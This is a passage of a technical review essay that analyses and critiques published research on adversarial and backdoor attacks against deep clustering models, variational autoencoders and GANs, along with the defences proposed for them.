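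The researchers altered every image in the test set and measured NMI against human labels. In the table, RUC is a model they treated as a defence, and CC (Contrastive Clustering) is an older model trained by contrastive learning.

| Model | CIFAR-10, NMI before and after | CIFAR-100, NMI before and after | STL-10, NMI before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.85 to 0.23 (−72.9%) | 0.57 to 0.12 (−78.9%) | 0.87 to 0.14 (−83.9%) |
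| RUC | 0.83 to 0.26 (−68.7%) | 0.55 to 0.23 (−58.2%) | 0.78 to 0.25 (−67.9%) |
| CC | 0.70 to 0.01 (−98.6%) | 0.43 to 0.03 (−93.0%) | 0.76 to 0.03 (−96.1%) |

These figures can't be used to compare the models' robustness, because the perturbation limits differed. On CIFAR-10, the researchers capped the perturbation at 0.03 for CC and at 0.22, about seven times as high, for SPICE. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CC limit is about the usual 8/255.

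Most of the altered images ended up in one or two clusters. For SPICE on STL-10, most of the test set ended up in the cluster that had held cats. This collapse explains why NMI fell so far. If four images start in clusters 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the attack moves them to 4, 3, 2 and 1, all four change clusters but NMI stays at 1, because renaming clusters doesn't affect it. If all four end up in cluster 1, NMI is 0.

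Chhabra and colleagues use this example to argue that their objective is stronger than the one used in attacks on classifiers. But the objective doesn't favour the collapse. When the model is certain of every assignment, reversing the clusters gives a total distance of 4√2, while moving everything to cluster 1 gives only 3√2 because the first image was already there. The collapse more likely comes from using a single generator for all images, which may learn one kind of pattern that puts nearly all of them in the same cluster.

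### Is the attack black-box?

Chhabra and colleagues describe their attack as black-box. The attacker knows the dataset but not the model, and can submit images and read the cluster probabilities. Training the generator seems to require more access than this. Adjusting G by gradient descent requires the slope of C at x + G(x), which depends on the victim model's parameters, and a query returns only the value of C.

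The attack copies the design of an earlier attack on classifiers, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) described in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. They train the generator directly against the victim and call this "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the model's parameters during training but not afterwards. For a black-box attack, they first query the victim to train a copy of it, then train the generator against the copy.

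In their appendix, Chhabra and colleagues call their method "derivative-free", like SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope by comparing the outputs for two slightly different images. However, they count two queries per step for SPSA and only one for their own attack, which leaves no second output to compare. Their description of the method also mentions no copy of the victim, except in the attack on a commercial service. They most likely ran the victim on their own computers and computed gradients through it. If so, the results in the table are semi-whitebox.

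Attacks could succeed much less often without direct access to the model. Against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, Xiao and colleagues succeeded on 94.7% and 99.3% of attempts with direct access, but on only 10.3% and 13.3% when they used a copy of each classifier trained once in advance. The rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when the attacker kept querying the victim with the generator's latest images and updating the copy. A similar black-box attack on deep clustering would therefore probably work, though less well than the reported one.

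The same doubt applies to the comparison with SPSA. With 400 queries each, SPSA lowered SPICE's NMI on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.64 and the generator lowered it to 0.24. If the generator had exact gradients and SPSA had to estimate them, the gap is weak evidence of which objective is better. The two attacks also used different perturbation norms.

Attacking a model called MiCE took between 2,244 and 3,142 queries, depending on the dataset. Each query is a batch of 256 images, so the attack needed about 574,000 to 804,000 image evaluations. Chhabra and colleagues call their attack's query counts "quite minimal", but a commercial service would probably notice that many evaluations, or at least charge for them.

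### Two defences

RUC, described by Park, Han and colleagues (2020) in *Improving Unsupervised Image Clustering With Robust Learning*, starts with the clusters found by an existing model and keeps the assignments that look reliable. An assignment can count as reliable if the model is confident in it or if the image's nearest neighbours in a separate embedding belong to the same cluster. RUC then retrains on these assignments and treats the remaining images as unlabelled. It also softens the pseudo-labels to prevent overconfidence and uses two networks to correct each other's predictions. The training loss contains no attacked images, so RUC is not an adversarially trained model, although Chhabra and colleagues present it as one.

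Park and colleagues reported that RUC was more robust to adversarial noise, and the 2022 experiments partly confirm this, since larger perturbations were needed to break it. But RUC's failure is not evidence against adversarial training for deep clustering. Chhabra and colleagues themselves suggest training a model on the output of attack generators, though this requires a lot of computation.

The other defence was SSD, an anomaly detector that flags an image if its embedding lies far from those of normal images. The researchers altered about half of 8,000 test images, chosen at random, and ran the detector on all of them. It flagged 11.7% of the altered images on CIFAR-10, 19.4% on CIFAR-100 and 11.7% on STL-10.

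A detector that examines images one at a time misses the most obvious sign of the attack, that most of the collection has moved into a single cluster. A defender could spot this without labels by counting the images in each cluster, but counting wouldn't help against an attacker who alters only a few images.

### The Face++ service

Chhabra and colleagues found that perturbations made for one model usually worked on the others, but they transferred poorly between SPICE and CC. They used this transferability to attack Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces by person. Face++ returns only the final groups, so the researchers trained a CC model as a surrogate on photographs of 28 people and built a generator to attack it. They uploaded altered versions of 10 photographs per person. Averaged over ten random selections, NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62.

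This result is stronger than it looks, because even random groupings have an NMI well above zero when the groups are small. Dividing 280 photographs at random into 28 groups of ten would give an NMI of about 0.37. The attack is also black-box with respect to the service, even if the generator used gradients from the surrogate.

The surrogate grouped even the clean faces poorly, with an NMI of only 0.30, which the attack reduced to 0.14. It's surprising that perturbations designed to fool such a weak model did so much damage to a nearly perfect one. They may have altered features that both models rely on, or the noise may simply have made the faces harder to recognise. Uploading photographs with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

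### Why a network learns the trigger

An attacker can also interfere before the model is frozen. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-only backdoor attack in which the attacker pastes triggers onto a small share of the training images. The main target is CC.

CC makes two altered copies of every training image, using changes such as cropping, flipping and recolouring. It trains with two losses at once. The instance-level loss is ordinary contrastive learning on the embeddings of the images in a batch. The cluster-level loss applies the same idea to clusters. It compares each cluster's list of membership probabilities across the first copies with its list across the second copies, and is low when the two lists match and differ from those of other clusters. An extra term keeps the network from putting every image into one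 cluster.

The trigger is a coloured patch made by enlarging a random grid of 4 by 4 pixels to about 50 pixels across. It is pasted at a random position. If the patch survives the cropping and colour changes, it appears in both copies and is one of the easiest features to match them by.

In a batch of 256 images, the network must pick an image's other copy from 511 candidates. If the attacker poisons 10% of the data, split evenly among ten patches, only two or three other images in the batch will carry the same patch. The patch alone therefore narrows the candidates to about six, so encoding it lowers the instance-level loss. Images with that patch then have similar embeddings and tend to get similar cluster probabilities. The cluster-level loss reinforces this because the probabilities agree across both copies.

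In the main experiments, each class has its own patch. If a patch appears only on images of aeroplanes during training, the model learns to use it as another feature of aeroplanes. At test time, the attacker pastes the patch onto an image of a dog, which moves that image's embedding towards those of aeroplanes.

The experiments with different triggers fit this account only in part. On ImageNet-10, a set of 13,000 photographs in ten classes, accuracy on triggered images was 82.9% with patches 40 pixels across, 73.3% with 50 pixels and 79.4% with 60. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cropping and colour changes destroy small patches more easily and that large ones interfere with the image. They also tried triggers that affect the whole image, such as a faint wave pattern or a slight warp. Cropping can't remove these, yet accuracy stayed between 81.7% and 85.8%. A trigger evidently has to be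 easy for the network to pick out, as well as survive cropping. None of these tests separates the effects of the two losses, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge for the whole-image triggers.

The successful trigger is a plainly visible patch. "Hidden" in the paper's title refers to the model's behaviour, which looks normal until the patch appears. Anyone who looked through the training images would see the patches, but people who collect unlabelled images in bulk rarely check them.

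The paper also says the attacker has no labels, although the experiments used the true classes to decide which patch went on which image. This may not matter much in practice, because at a 10% poisoning rate on ImageNet-10 the attacker has 1,300 images to sort and could do it by eye.

### Results by poisoning rate

Pasting the patches onto test images barely affected a model trained on clean data. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on ImageNet-10, 0.3 on STL-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet-Dogs, a set of 15 dog breeds. The larger drops below therefore come from training on poisoned data.

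| Poisoning rate | ImageNet-10, clean / triggered accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Dogs, clean / triggered accuracy (%) | STL-10, clean / triggered accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 89.0 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 74.8 / 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 | 40.5 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 | 25.1 / 10.1 | 76.5 / 10.4 |
| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 9.6 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 | 35.1 / 7.2 | 74.5 / 8.4 |

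Clean performance held up except on ImageNet-Dogs at 10%. That was probably an unstable training run, since accuracy was back to normal at 15%.

A poisoning rate of 5% lowered performance on triggered images by 2 points for ImageNet-10 and 69 points for STL-10. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the classes separate, and say that fine-grained or visually diverse datasets are easier to disrupt. This makes sense for dog breeds but is less convincing for STL-10, which has ten everyday categories, such as cars and horses, and which CC clusters fairly well.

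The attack also worked on three other contrastive clustering models, tested on ImageNet-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 28.8% on VTCC, from 90.5% to 65.6% on SACC and from 90.7% to 70.9% on PCLC. Even at the lowest rate tested, an attacker has to poison one training image in twenty, which is a large share if the images come from all over the web.

As a defence, Zhou and colleagues tried knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student was the poisoned model, and the teacher was a model trained without poisoned images. For the distillation, they used a manually screened set of clean images about a tenth the size of the dataset. After 50 passes through this set, accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, and NMI rose from 0.557 to 0.786. The recovery was substantial but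 incomplete, and it depends on the defender having a clean teacher. If that teacher clusters well, the defender could use it instead of the poisoned model.

### Scrambling clusters or steering images

An attacker can benefit just from moving images out of their proper cluster, wherever they end up. For example, a person may want to stop a service from grouping all the photographs of her together. Sabotaging a whole collection is harder against a frozen model, because the attacker has to alter every image she wants to move or add a trigger to it.

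Steering images to a chosen cluster is more useful for deception than pushing them into any wrong one. Chhabra and colleagues imagine an attacker who gets malware grouped with harmless programs, or who tampers with a wearable sensor so that an elderly person's fall looks like ordinary activity. In both cases, assignment to a random wrong cluster might still raise an alarm.

The attacks in the 2022 experiments only scrambled the clusters. The collapse moved many images to the same cluster, but the attacker didn't choose which one. Chhabra and colleagues mention a targeted version but give no results for it. It replaces M with a list that has 1 for the desired cluster and 0 for the others, and the attacker minimises the distance instead of maximising it.

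The backdoor seems better suited to steering images into a chosen cluster, since each patch is tied to one. Zhou and colleagues include sending images to a target cluster among the attacker's aims, but they report only overall scores, not how many triggered images reached the cluster associated with their patch.

Researchers normally compute clustering accuracy by pairing clusters with classes in whichever way gives the highest score. With ten of each, the average over all possible pairings is exactly 10%, so the best pairing gives at least 10%. Three of the accuracy scores on triggered STL-10 images are below 10%, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues kept the pairing from the clean images. If so, low accuracy could mean either that images scattered across clusters or that whole classes moved together into the wrong clusters.

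NMI helps to distinguish these cases because it does not depend on the clusters' names. On STL-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, the NMI of triggered images was 0.436, although accuracy was 10.4%. Many images evidently moved in groups, as they would if the patches were controlling their cluster assignments. On ImageNet-Dogs at 20%, NMI was 0.006, so hardly any of the original grouping remained.

A test with a single trigger gave weaker evidence that an attacker can steer images into a chosen cluster. Zhou and colleagues poisoned one ImageNet-10 class, then pasted its patch onto images of the other classes. If the patch had moved them all into one cluster, accuracy would have fallen to near 10%. It fell only from 89.3% to 80.5%, so most of the images stayed in their original clusters.

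## Variational autoencoders: perturbed inputs that reconstruct as something else

An autoencoder outputs a whole image rather than a cluster assignment, so an attacker can try to alter a photograph slightly to make the autoencoder reconstruct a different photograph of her choice. Most research on these attacks concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs).

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagine a sender and a receiver who save bandwidth by sharing a VAE. The sender transmits only the latent code of each image, and the receiver runs the decoder. The attacker gives the sender a perturbed picture of a kitten, which the decoder reconstructs as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. In a version by Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, the sender's image shows a contract, and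 the receiver gets a different contract. The attacker needs a copy of the VAE but no access to the connection. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and neither study attacked a compression system in real use.

Where a high reconstruction error serves as an alarm, the attacker's aim reverses, and she wants the model to reconstruct a suspicious input well.

### The encoder's distribution and the training loss

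The encoder of a VAE turns an image x into a normal distribution q(z|x) over latent codes. For each entry of the code, it returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the model draws a code z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the decoder reconstructs the image from z. Training minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first part is the reconstruction error, averaged over the codes that the encoder might draw. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with p(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

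For a single entry, the second part equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). With μ = 0, it is zero at σ = 1 and 1.81 at σ = 0.1, so minimising it keeps the codes noisy. Reducing the noise lowers the reconstruction error, because the decoder can restore more detail when a code identifies its image precisely. The noise that remains after training is a compromise between these two effects.

### The latent attack

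The decoder never sees the input image, only a code. If the attacker can make q(z|x + δ) equal to q(z|x_target), the decoder will receive the same codes as for the target and return the same reconstruction, whatever the altered image looks like. She can therefore leave the decoder out of the calculation and

minimise KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ q(z|x_target)) + λ‖δ‖.

The target's code distribution is the reference output, and λ sets the weight given to the size of the change. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) introduced this attack in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, where they also required every pixel value to stay within its valid range. The attack is white-box because the search follows the gradient through the encoder. An attacker can use the same objective on the encoder inside a text-to-image model.

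Tabacof and colleagues first tried to minimise the distance between the reconstruction and the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They targeted the latent code instead because it is the model's bottleneck. Their VAE for MNIST digits uses 20 latent variables per image, and the one for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, uses 100.

They don't explain the blurring in detail. One likely reason is that blending the two pictures reduces the pixel-by-pixel distance to the target. If a pixel is black in the original and white in the target, turning it grey halves the distance, so a murky blend is closer to the target than a clean copy of the original. The gradient also has to pass back through the decoder before it reaches the encoder, which makes the search harder. Matching the codes avoids both problems.

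### Why noise in the encoder matters

If the altered image and the target have the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence for one entry of the code is

KL = (difference in means)² / (2σ²).

A difference of 0.5 gives 12.5 at σ = 0.1 but 0.125 at σ = 1, so the attacker gains less from closing the same gap when the encoder is noisier.

Suppose an encoder takes a single pixel x and returns the mean 2x. The original pixel is 0.2 and the target is 0.45, so the means are 0.4 and 0.9. With λ = 1, the attacker minimises (0.5 − 2δ)²/(2σ²) + |δ|. At σ = 0.1, the best change is δ = 0.2475, which closes 99% of the gap between the means. At σ = 1, the best change is zero. The larger noise doesn't stop her from moving the mean, though, because lowering λ to 0.01 gives δ = 0.2475 again.

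The protection comes from how noise affects the decoder during training. Two normal distributions with means 0.5 apart overlap by about 1% at σ = 0.1 and by 80% at σ = 1. With little noise, the decoder can nearly always distinguish the codes of two training images whose means are 0.5 apart, so it can learn to return unrelated pictures for them. With more noise, it often receives the same code for both images, and it keeps its average error low by returning an image in between. At σ = 1, an attacker would have to move the mean by 5, ten times as far as at σ = 0.1, to get an equally distinct code (a KL divergence of 12.5).

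*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument in general terms. An encoder with almost no noise can act like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes belong to very different images. More noise forces similar codes to produce similar images, but also blurs the reconstructions.

### Attacks through the output or a classifier

Kos and colleagues compared three attacks, mostly on a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a GAN discriminator to make its reconstructions sharper. Their latent attack uses the ordinary distance between codes instead of the KL divergence. Their output attack uses the VAE's training loss, with the target's reconstruction in place of the original image. For the classifier attack, they trained a classifier to recognise digits from the latent codes, then altered the image until the classifier labelled it as the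 target digit.

| Attack | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images, MNIST / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 / 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 / 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 / 242 |

The classifier attack fooled the classifier almost every time on MNIST but often failed to change the reconstruction as intended. Kos and colleagues scored the attacks with a stricter test, encoding each reconstruction again and checking whether the classifier recognised the target digit in the new code. When the target was a 4, no reconstruction counted as a 4, and most looked like 5s. They attribute this to codes unlike any in the training data, which the classifier confidently assigns to a digit but the decoder can't turn into a plausible picture.

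On SVHN, the latent attack produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, compared with about 5 for the output attack. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the output attack gave slightly better results with a smaller change to the image. Kos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results".

They report that the two attacks did equally well on MNIST, but part of the evidence looks wrong. For one choice of targets, the success rates of the latent and output attacks are identical to two decimal places for all 90 pairs of digits. They say this is expected because the target images were the same, but two searches with different loss functions would be unlikely to agree so exactly. A copied table seems more likely. In another test, with targets averaged over many images, neither attack was better for every target digit.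 When the target was a 1, the latent attack succeeded in 60% of attempts and the output attack in 32%, averaged over the starting digits. When the target was an 8, the rates were 66% and 96%.

These results show that output attacks can do more than blur the picture. Kos and colleagues found their own output attack "very successful", and suspect that Tabacof and colleagues had tried something similar. Success evidently depends heavily on the details of the loss, the optimiser and the model. For example, a single step of the fast gradient sign method with the output loss changed the digit in only 2 of 100 VAE-GAN reconstructions.

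The perturbations were also large. The average change of 2.96 on MNIST equals turning about nine pixels from black to white. Spread over the image, it is about 0.1 per pixel, over three times the usual limit of 8/255. On SVHN, 2 of the 12 altered images that Kos and colleagues show looked like zeros before the autoencoder processed them, so in those images the attack had partly drawn the target into the input.

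### Input distortion against output distortion

A reconstruction has no label for an attack to change, so there is no obvious point at which the attack succeeds. Tabacof and colleagues therefore plotted the whole trade-off, running the attack with 100 values of λ on each of 25 pairs of images. The horizontal axis shows the size of the change to the input, where 1 is the distance between the original and the target. The vertical axis shows how far the reconstruction is from the target. It runs from 1, for the reconstruction of the unaltered original, to 0, for the model's reconstruction of the target.

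The curves fell in nearly straight lines until the reconstruction matched the target, then levelled off. Moving the output closer to the target required a proportional change to the input, and changes as small as those that fool a classifier barely altered the reconstruction. Tabacof and colleagues found the same near-linear relationship in the scores that classifiers compute just before the final probabilities. A classifier's last step, which an autoencoder lacks, turns a steady drift in these scores into a sudden switch from one class to another.

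Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used the area under the curve as a score, given here out of 100. A lower score means a more vulnerable model. If the curve falls in a straight line to zero at an input change of h, the score is 50h, so a score of 25 corresponds to a change half as large as replacing the original with the target.

They tested 20 pairs of images from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. One of their models, DRAW, is a VAE that builds an image in steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on part of the image at a time. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

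| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with fully connected layers | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

No attack produced a convincing reconstruction of the target without visibly changing the input. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that DRAW is the most resistant model, and that its repeated steps and attention mechanism both contribute to its resistance.

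The conclusion about repeated steps depends heavily on results from the latent attack. Without attention, increasing the steps from 1 to 16 raised the score from 19 to 75 against the latent attack, but the score against the output attack barely changed, from 27 to 26. A defender has to expect whichever attack is stronger, so the extra steps gave little protection on their own.

The score of 95 is also implausibly high as a measure of robustness. An attacker can always fade the original image into the target. If the autoencoder reproduces each blend faithfully, its output moves towards the target at the same rate as its input, which gives a score of 50. The latent attack did far worse than blending would, so its search probably failed. Even so, DRAW with attention and 16 steps had the highest score against the output attack too.

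### Maximum damage and direct changes to the code

An attacker who only wants to ruin the reconstruction doesn't need a target. Kos and colleagues tried to maximise the distance between the codes of the original and altered images, with a penalty on the size of the change. This usually failed because the distance can grow without limit, so the search produced badly distorted images. The maximum-damage attack uses a fixed limit instead:

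maximise ‖g(z_altered) − g(z_clean)‖, with ‖δ‖ ≤ c,

where g is the decoder. The model's own clean reconstruction is the reference output.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, used this attack to find which part of the encoder is vulnerable. They let the altered image affect only the mean of the code, only the standard deviation, or both. Most of the damage came through the mean. They allowed large perturbations, with an L2 norm of up to 10, which is enough to turn 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image from black to white.

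An attacker who can change the latent code doesn't need to fool the encoder. In the kitten scenario, she could intercept the transmission and replace the code with that of any picture she likes. If she can make only a small change, she can search for the one that moves the decoder's output furthest, and her success depends on how smooth the decoder is. A digital signature on the code would reveal tampering in transit, but it wouldn't help against a perturbed image, because the sender would unknowingly sign the wrong code.

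### Smoother codes and several latent layers

One way to make a VAE more robust is to multiply the KL term in the training loss by a factor β greater than 1. The resulting model, called a β-VAE, has noisier codes, but the stronger penalty also pushes the codes of all images towards the same distribution. This removes information about each image, so reconstruction quality drops substantially.

Willetts and colleagues instead increased the penalty on total correlation, which measures how strongly the entries of the code depend on each other across the whole dataset:

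TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(zₙ)).

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over all the images. An attacker can exploit gaps in this distribution, where no image has its code, because training doesn't constrain what the decoder returns there. Many gaps show up as dependence between the code's entries, so the penalty tends to fill them without forcing every code towards the same distribution. The resulting β-TCVAE loses less reconstruction quality than a β-VAE, but it still loses fine facial features on CelebA as β rises.

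To recover the detail, Willetts and colleagues combined the penalty with several layers of latent codes in a model they call the Seatbelt-VAE, whose decoder takes all the layers as input. The penalty did not help an earlier design whose decoder used only the lowest layer, probably because the attacker then needed to control only that layer. The Seatbelt-VAE's reconstructions were comparable to a standard VAE's and often better, and they deteriorated more slowly than the β-TCVAE's as β rose.

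At the largest values of β, the loss the latent attack could reach on rendered chairs and faces was about ten million times higher than without the extra penalty. This figure is hard to interpret because the KL divergence depends on both the gap between the means and the encoder's noise, which differs between models. A more direct measure, the negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code, only doubled. Willetts and colleagues also measured the distance between the attacked output and the target, and concluded that poorer reconstructions did not explain why the attacks failed.

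They then trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the encoder. Adding the reported drops to the attacked accuracies gives the clean accuracies.

| Dataset | VAE, clean / attacked accuracy (%) | β-TCVAE, clean / attacked accuracy (%) | Seatbelt-VAE, clean / attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 72 / 15 | 69 / 46 | 78 / 57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57 / 16 | 49 / 26 | 48 / 39 |

On CIFAR-10, the Seatbelt-VAE's codes were much more robust, but clean accuracy was 9 points lower, so the codes had lost some useful information about the images. On SVHN, clean accuracy did not drop. All these attacks used λ = 1, though, and as the one-pixel example shows, the same λ can restrict the attacker more when the encoder is noisier. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore come from a weaker attack, and choosing λ separately for each model would have made the comparison fairer.

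### What a guarantee covers

Camuto and colleagues wanted to know how large a perturbation a VAE can withstand. They call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to land within distance r of the clean one. The clean reconstruction here is the decoder's output for the mean code, without noise. The robustness margin R is the size below which every perturbation meets this condition. For small perturbations, they prove approximately that

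R ≥ (smallest σ) × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

Here p is the probability that an unperturbed image's noisy reconstruction falls within r. Φ⁻¹ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for p = 50% and 1.28 for p = 90%. J is the table of how fast each mean changes with each pixel, and ‖J‖ is its Frobenius norm.

If the smallest σ is 0.1, p is 90% and ‖J‖ is 2, the bound is 0.064. Raising σ to 1 would multiply the bound by ten if nothing else changed, but more noise scatters the reconstructions. If p falls to 60%, the bound is only 0.13, and below 50% there is no guarantee for that r. A defender can then choose a larger r, but must accept less accurate reconstructions.

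The margin also measures closeness to the model's clean output, not to the original image, so a VAE that returned the same grey rectangle for every input would count as perfectly robust. A robustness score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of reconstruction quality.

The bound by Camuto and colleagues leaves out terms that can matter for larger perturbations. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) derives a lower bound that can certify a VAE against every perturbation up to a given size. It relies on limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If an encoder at most doubles distances and a decoder at most triples them, a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the noise-free reconstruction by at most 0.6.

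In their experiments, the amount of encoder noise affected the estimated margin much less than the choice of Lipschitz constant did. Noise helps because it encourages a smooth mapping during training, so it matters less in a model that is smooth by construction.

The limit is also likely to remove some detail from reconstructions. If the encoder can at most double distances, two photographs 0.2 apart have means at most 0.4 apart. With σ = 0.5, their code distributions overlap by at least 69%, and the decoder will reproduce the difference between them poorly.

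### Correcting the code after an attack

Kuzina and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the trained model unchanged. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to move the encoder's code towards codes that are more probable given the image. The altered image still looks mostly like the original, so a code that decodes to a different picture is improbable given that image, and the correction should move away from that code.

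The correction takes extra computation for every image. It seems to reduce reconstruction quality only slightly, since Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that it largely preserves unaltered inputs. They also tested it against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and includes it in her search.

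### Did weak gradients make autoencoders look robust?

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that earlier attacks often failed to find the worst perturbation, which made autoencoders look more robust than they are. They attribute this to ill-conditioned layers, which stretch some directions far more than others. A layer that multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.001 also shrinks the gradient in the second direction a thousandfold during backpropagation. After several such layers, the attack may have almost no gradient to follow.

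Their attack, GRILL, measures the disturbance after every layer as well as at the output, and will

maximise D_out × (D₁ + D₂ + …),

where each D is the distance between the clean and altered values at that point. With a single intermediate distance D₁, the gradient is D₁∇D_out + D_out∇D₁. Suppose that D₁ = 0.3, D_out = 0.2 and the two slopes are ∇D_out = 0.0001 and ∇D₁ = 0.5. The first term is then 0.00003 and the second is 0.1, so the search can continue even though the output's own gradient has almost vanished.

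The experiments compared GRILL with ordinary latent and output attacks on five autoencoders. In the main tests, a single perturbation had to work on all images under an L-infinity limit, and the score was the average change in the output over 2,000 images. The table shows how much more damage GRILL did than the strongest ordinary attack tested.

| Model | Gain without a defence | Largest gain against the Monte Carlo defence |
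|---|---|---|
| NVAE, a VAE with many latent layers | 38% to 57% | 102% |
| DiffAE, with a diffusion model as decoder | 14% to 16% | 15% |
| TC-VAE, with a total correlation penalty | up to 13% | 35% |
| β-VAE | little or none | 78% |
| MAE, which fills in hidden patches of an image | little or none | none |

The NVAE result is worded ambiguously, but it most likely describes a range of gains, as the DiffAE result does. Among the results without a defence, the NVAE result is the most worrying because the perturbations were small, with limits of 0.025 to 0.05. The limits for DiffAE were 0.21 to 0.30, which is seven to ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

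NVAE has many severely ill-conditioned layers, DiffAE has one near the end of its encoder, and the other three models are only mildly affected. GRILL's gains without a defence broadly fit this pattern. TC-VAE is an exception, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues accept that GRILL must have some other advantage on that model.

Their explanation is probably also incomplete for the other models. A tiny gradient usually means that small changes to the input have little effect, so it hides a weakness only if the effect grows once the input has moved some distance. Adam, the optimiser they used, also rescales gradients by their recent size, which should compensate when all of them are small. GRILL may do better partly because disturbing many layers at once leads the search in a more damaging direction. The product does matter, since GRILL did less damage when they removed the output distance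 and added up the other distances.

A more serious problem is that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL only with latent attacks on NVAE and DiffAE, leaving out the output attack because decoding is slow in these models. Against DRAW, the output attack had found weaknesses that the latent attack missed. An ordinary output attack on NVAE might therefore have narrowed the gap with GRILL.

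Earlier tests seem to have overstated the robustness of some autoencoders, but not all. An undefended β-VAE looked about as vulnerable to GRILL as to the older attacks. The Monte Carlo defence held up less well than results from the older attacks suggested, although it still reduced the damage from GRILL. None of these studies ran GRILL on the Seatbelt-VAE. It would be an obvious model to retest because it has several latent layers, like NVAE, and the evidence for its robustness comes from the older latent and output attacks.

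## GANs: hidden triggers in the generator and poisoned training data

A GAN's generator takes only a vector of random numbers, called noise, as input, so an attacker has no input image to perturb. Users usually draw new noise from a normal distribution for each image. An attacker who controls the noise can search for a vector that produces a picture she wants, much as she could replace the latent code of a VAE, but she is limited to pictures the generator can produce. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, searched for noise that would make a generator of handwritten digits return an icon of a devil's face. The closest output was still far from a copy, with a squared distance of 821 from the icon, summed over all pixels. The best match among a million random outputs had a distance of 1,820.

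To make the generator produce an image it otherwise wouldn't, an attacker has to interfere with training. If she controls the training process, she can plant a backdoor that makes the generator produce that image when given a particular noise vector. If she controls only the training data, she can change which features tend to appear together in the generated images.

### Why poisoned data alone makes a poor backdoor

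Rawat and colleagues assume a victim who downloads a trained generator. StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, reportedly took more than 41 days to train on a single GPU, so few users would train their own. The attacker has two objectives in publishing an altered generator, G*. "Target fidelity" means that G* produces the attacker's chosen picture when it receives the trigger, a noise vector. "Attack stealth" means that G* produces the same kinds of images as a clean generator when it receives ordinary noise.

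The harm depends on who picks the noise. An insider might supply the trigger directly. An outsider could publish sample code that sets the random number generator to a known state, so that the victim's program draws the trigger. If the attacker has no control over the noise, the picture will almost certainly never appear. Rawat and colleagues argue that the victim could still suffer, because a company that had used the generator to make training data might have to prove that the data contains no offensive or illegal images.

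The simplest attack adds copies of the target picture to the training data. If the attacker adds p copies to n real images, a generator that learns the data perfectly will return the target for a share p/(p + n) of all noise vectors. The target isn't linked to a trigger, so at a poisoning rate of 10%, it would make up one in ten ordinary outputs. Rawat and colleagues needed at least that rate to get a reasonable likeness, and poisoning at that level also destabilised training. A lower rate would make the attack harder to notice but the likeness worse.

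Another simple attack meets both objectives perfectly. The attacker adds a second generator and a switch that runs it only when the input noise matches the trigger. Anyone who can inspect the model will see the extra branch, but a customer who can only query it over the internet will not.

### BAAAN: a second discriminator

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, had already found a way to tie target images to a trigger. Their attacker trains one generator against two discriminators. Discriminator D compares the generator's ordinary outputs with real images, while D_bd compares its outputs on triggered noise with images from the attacker's target set. The generator is trained to

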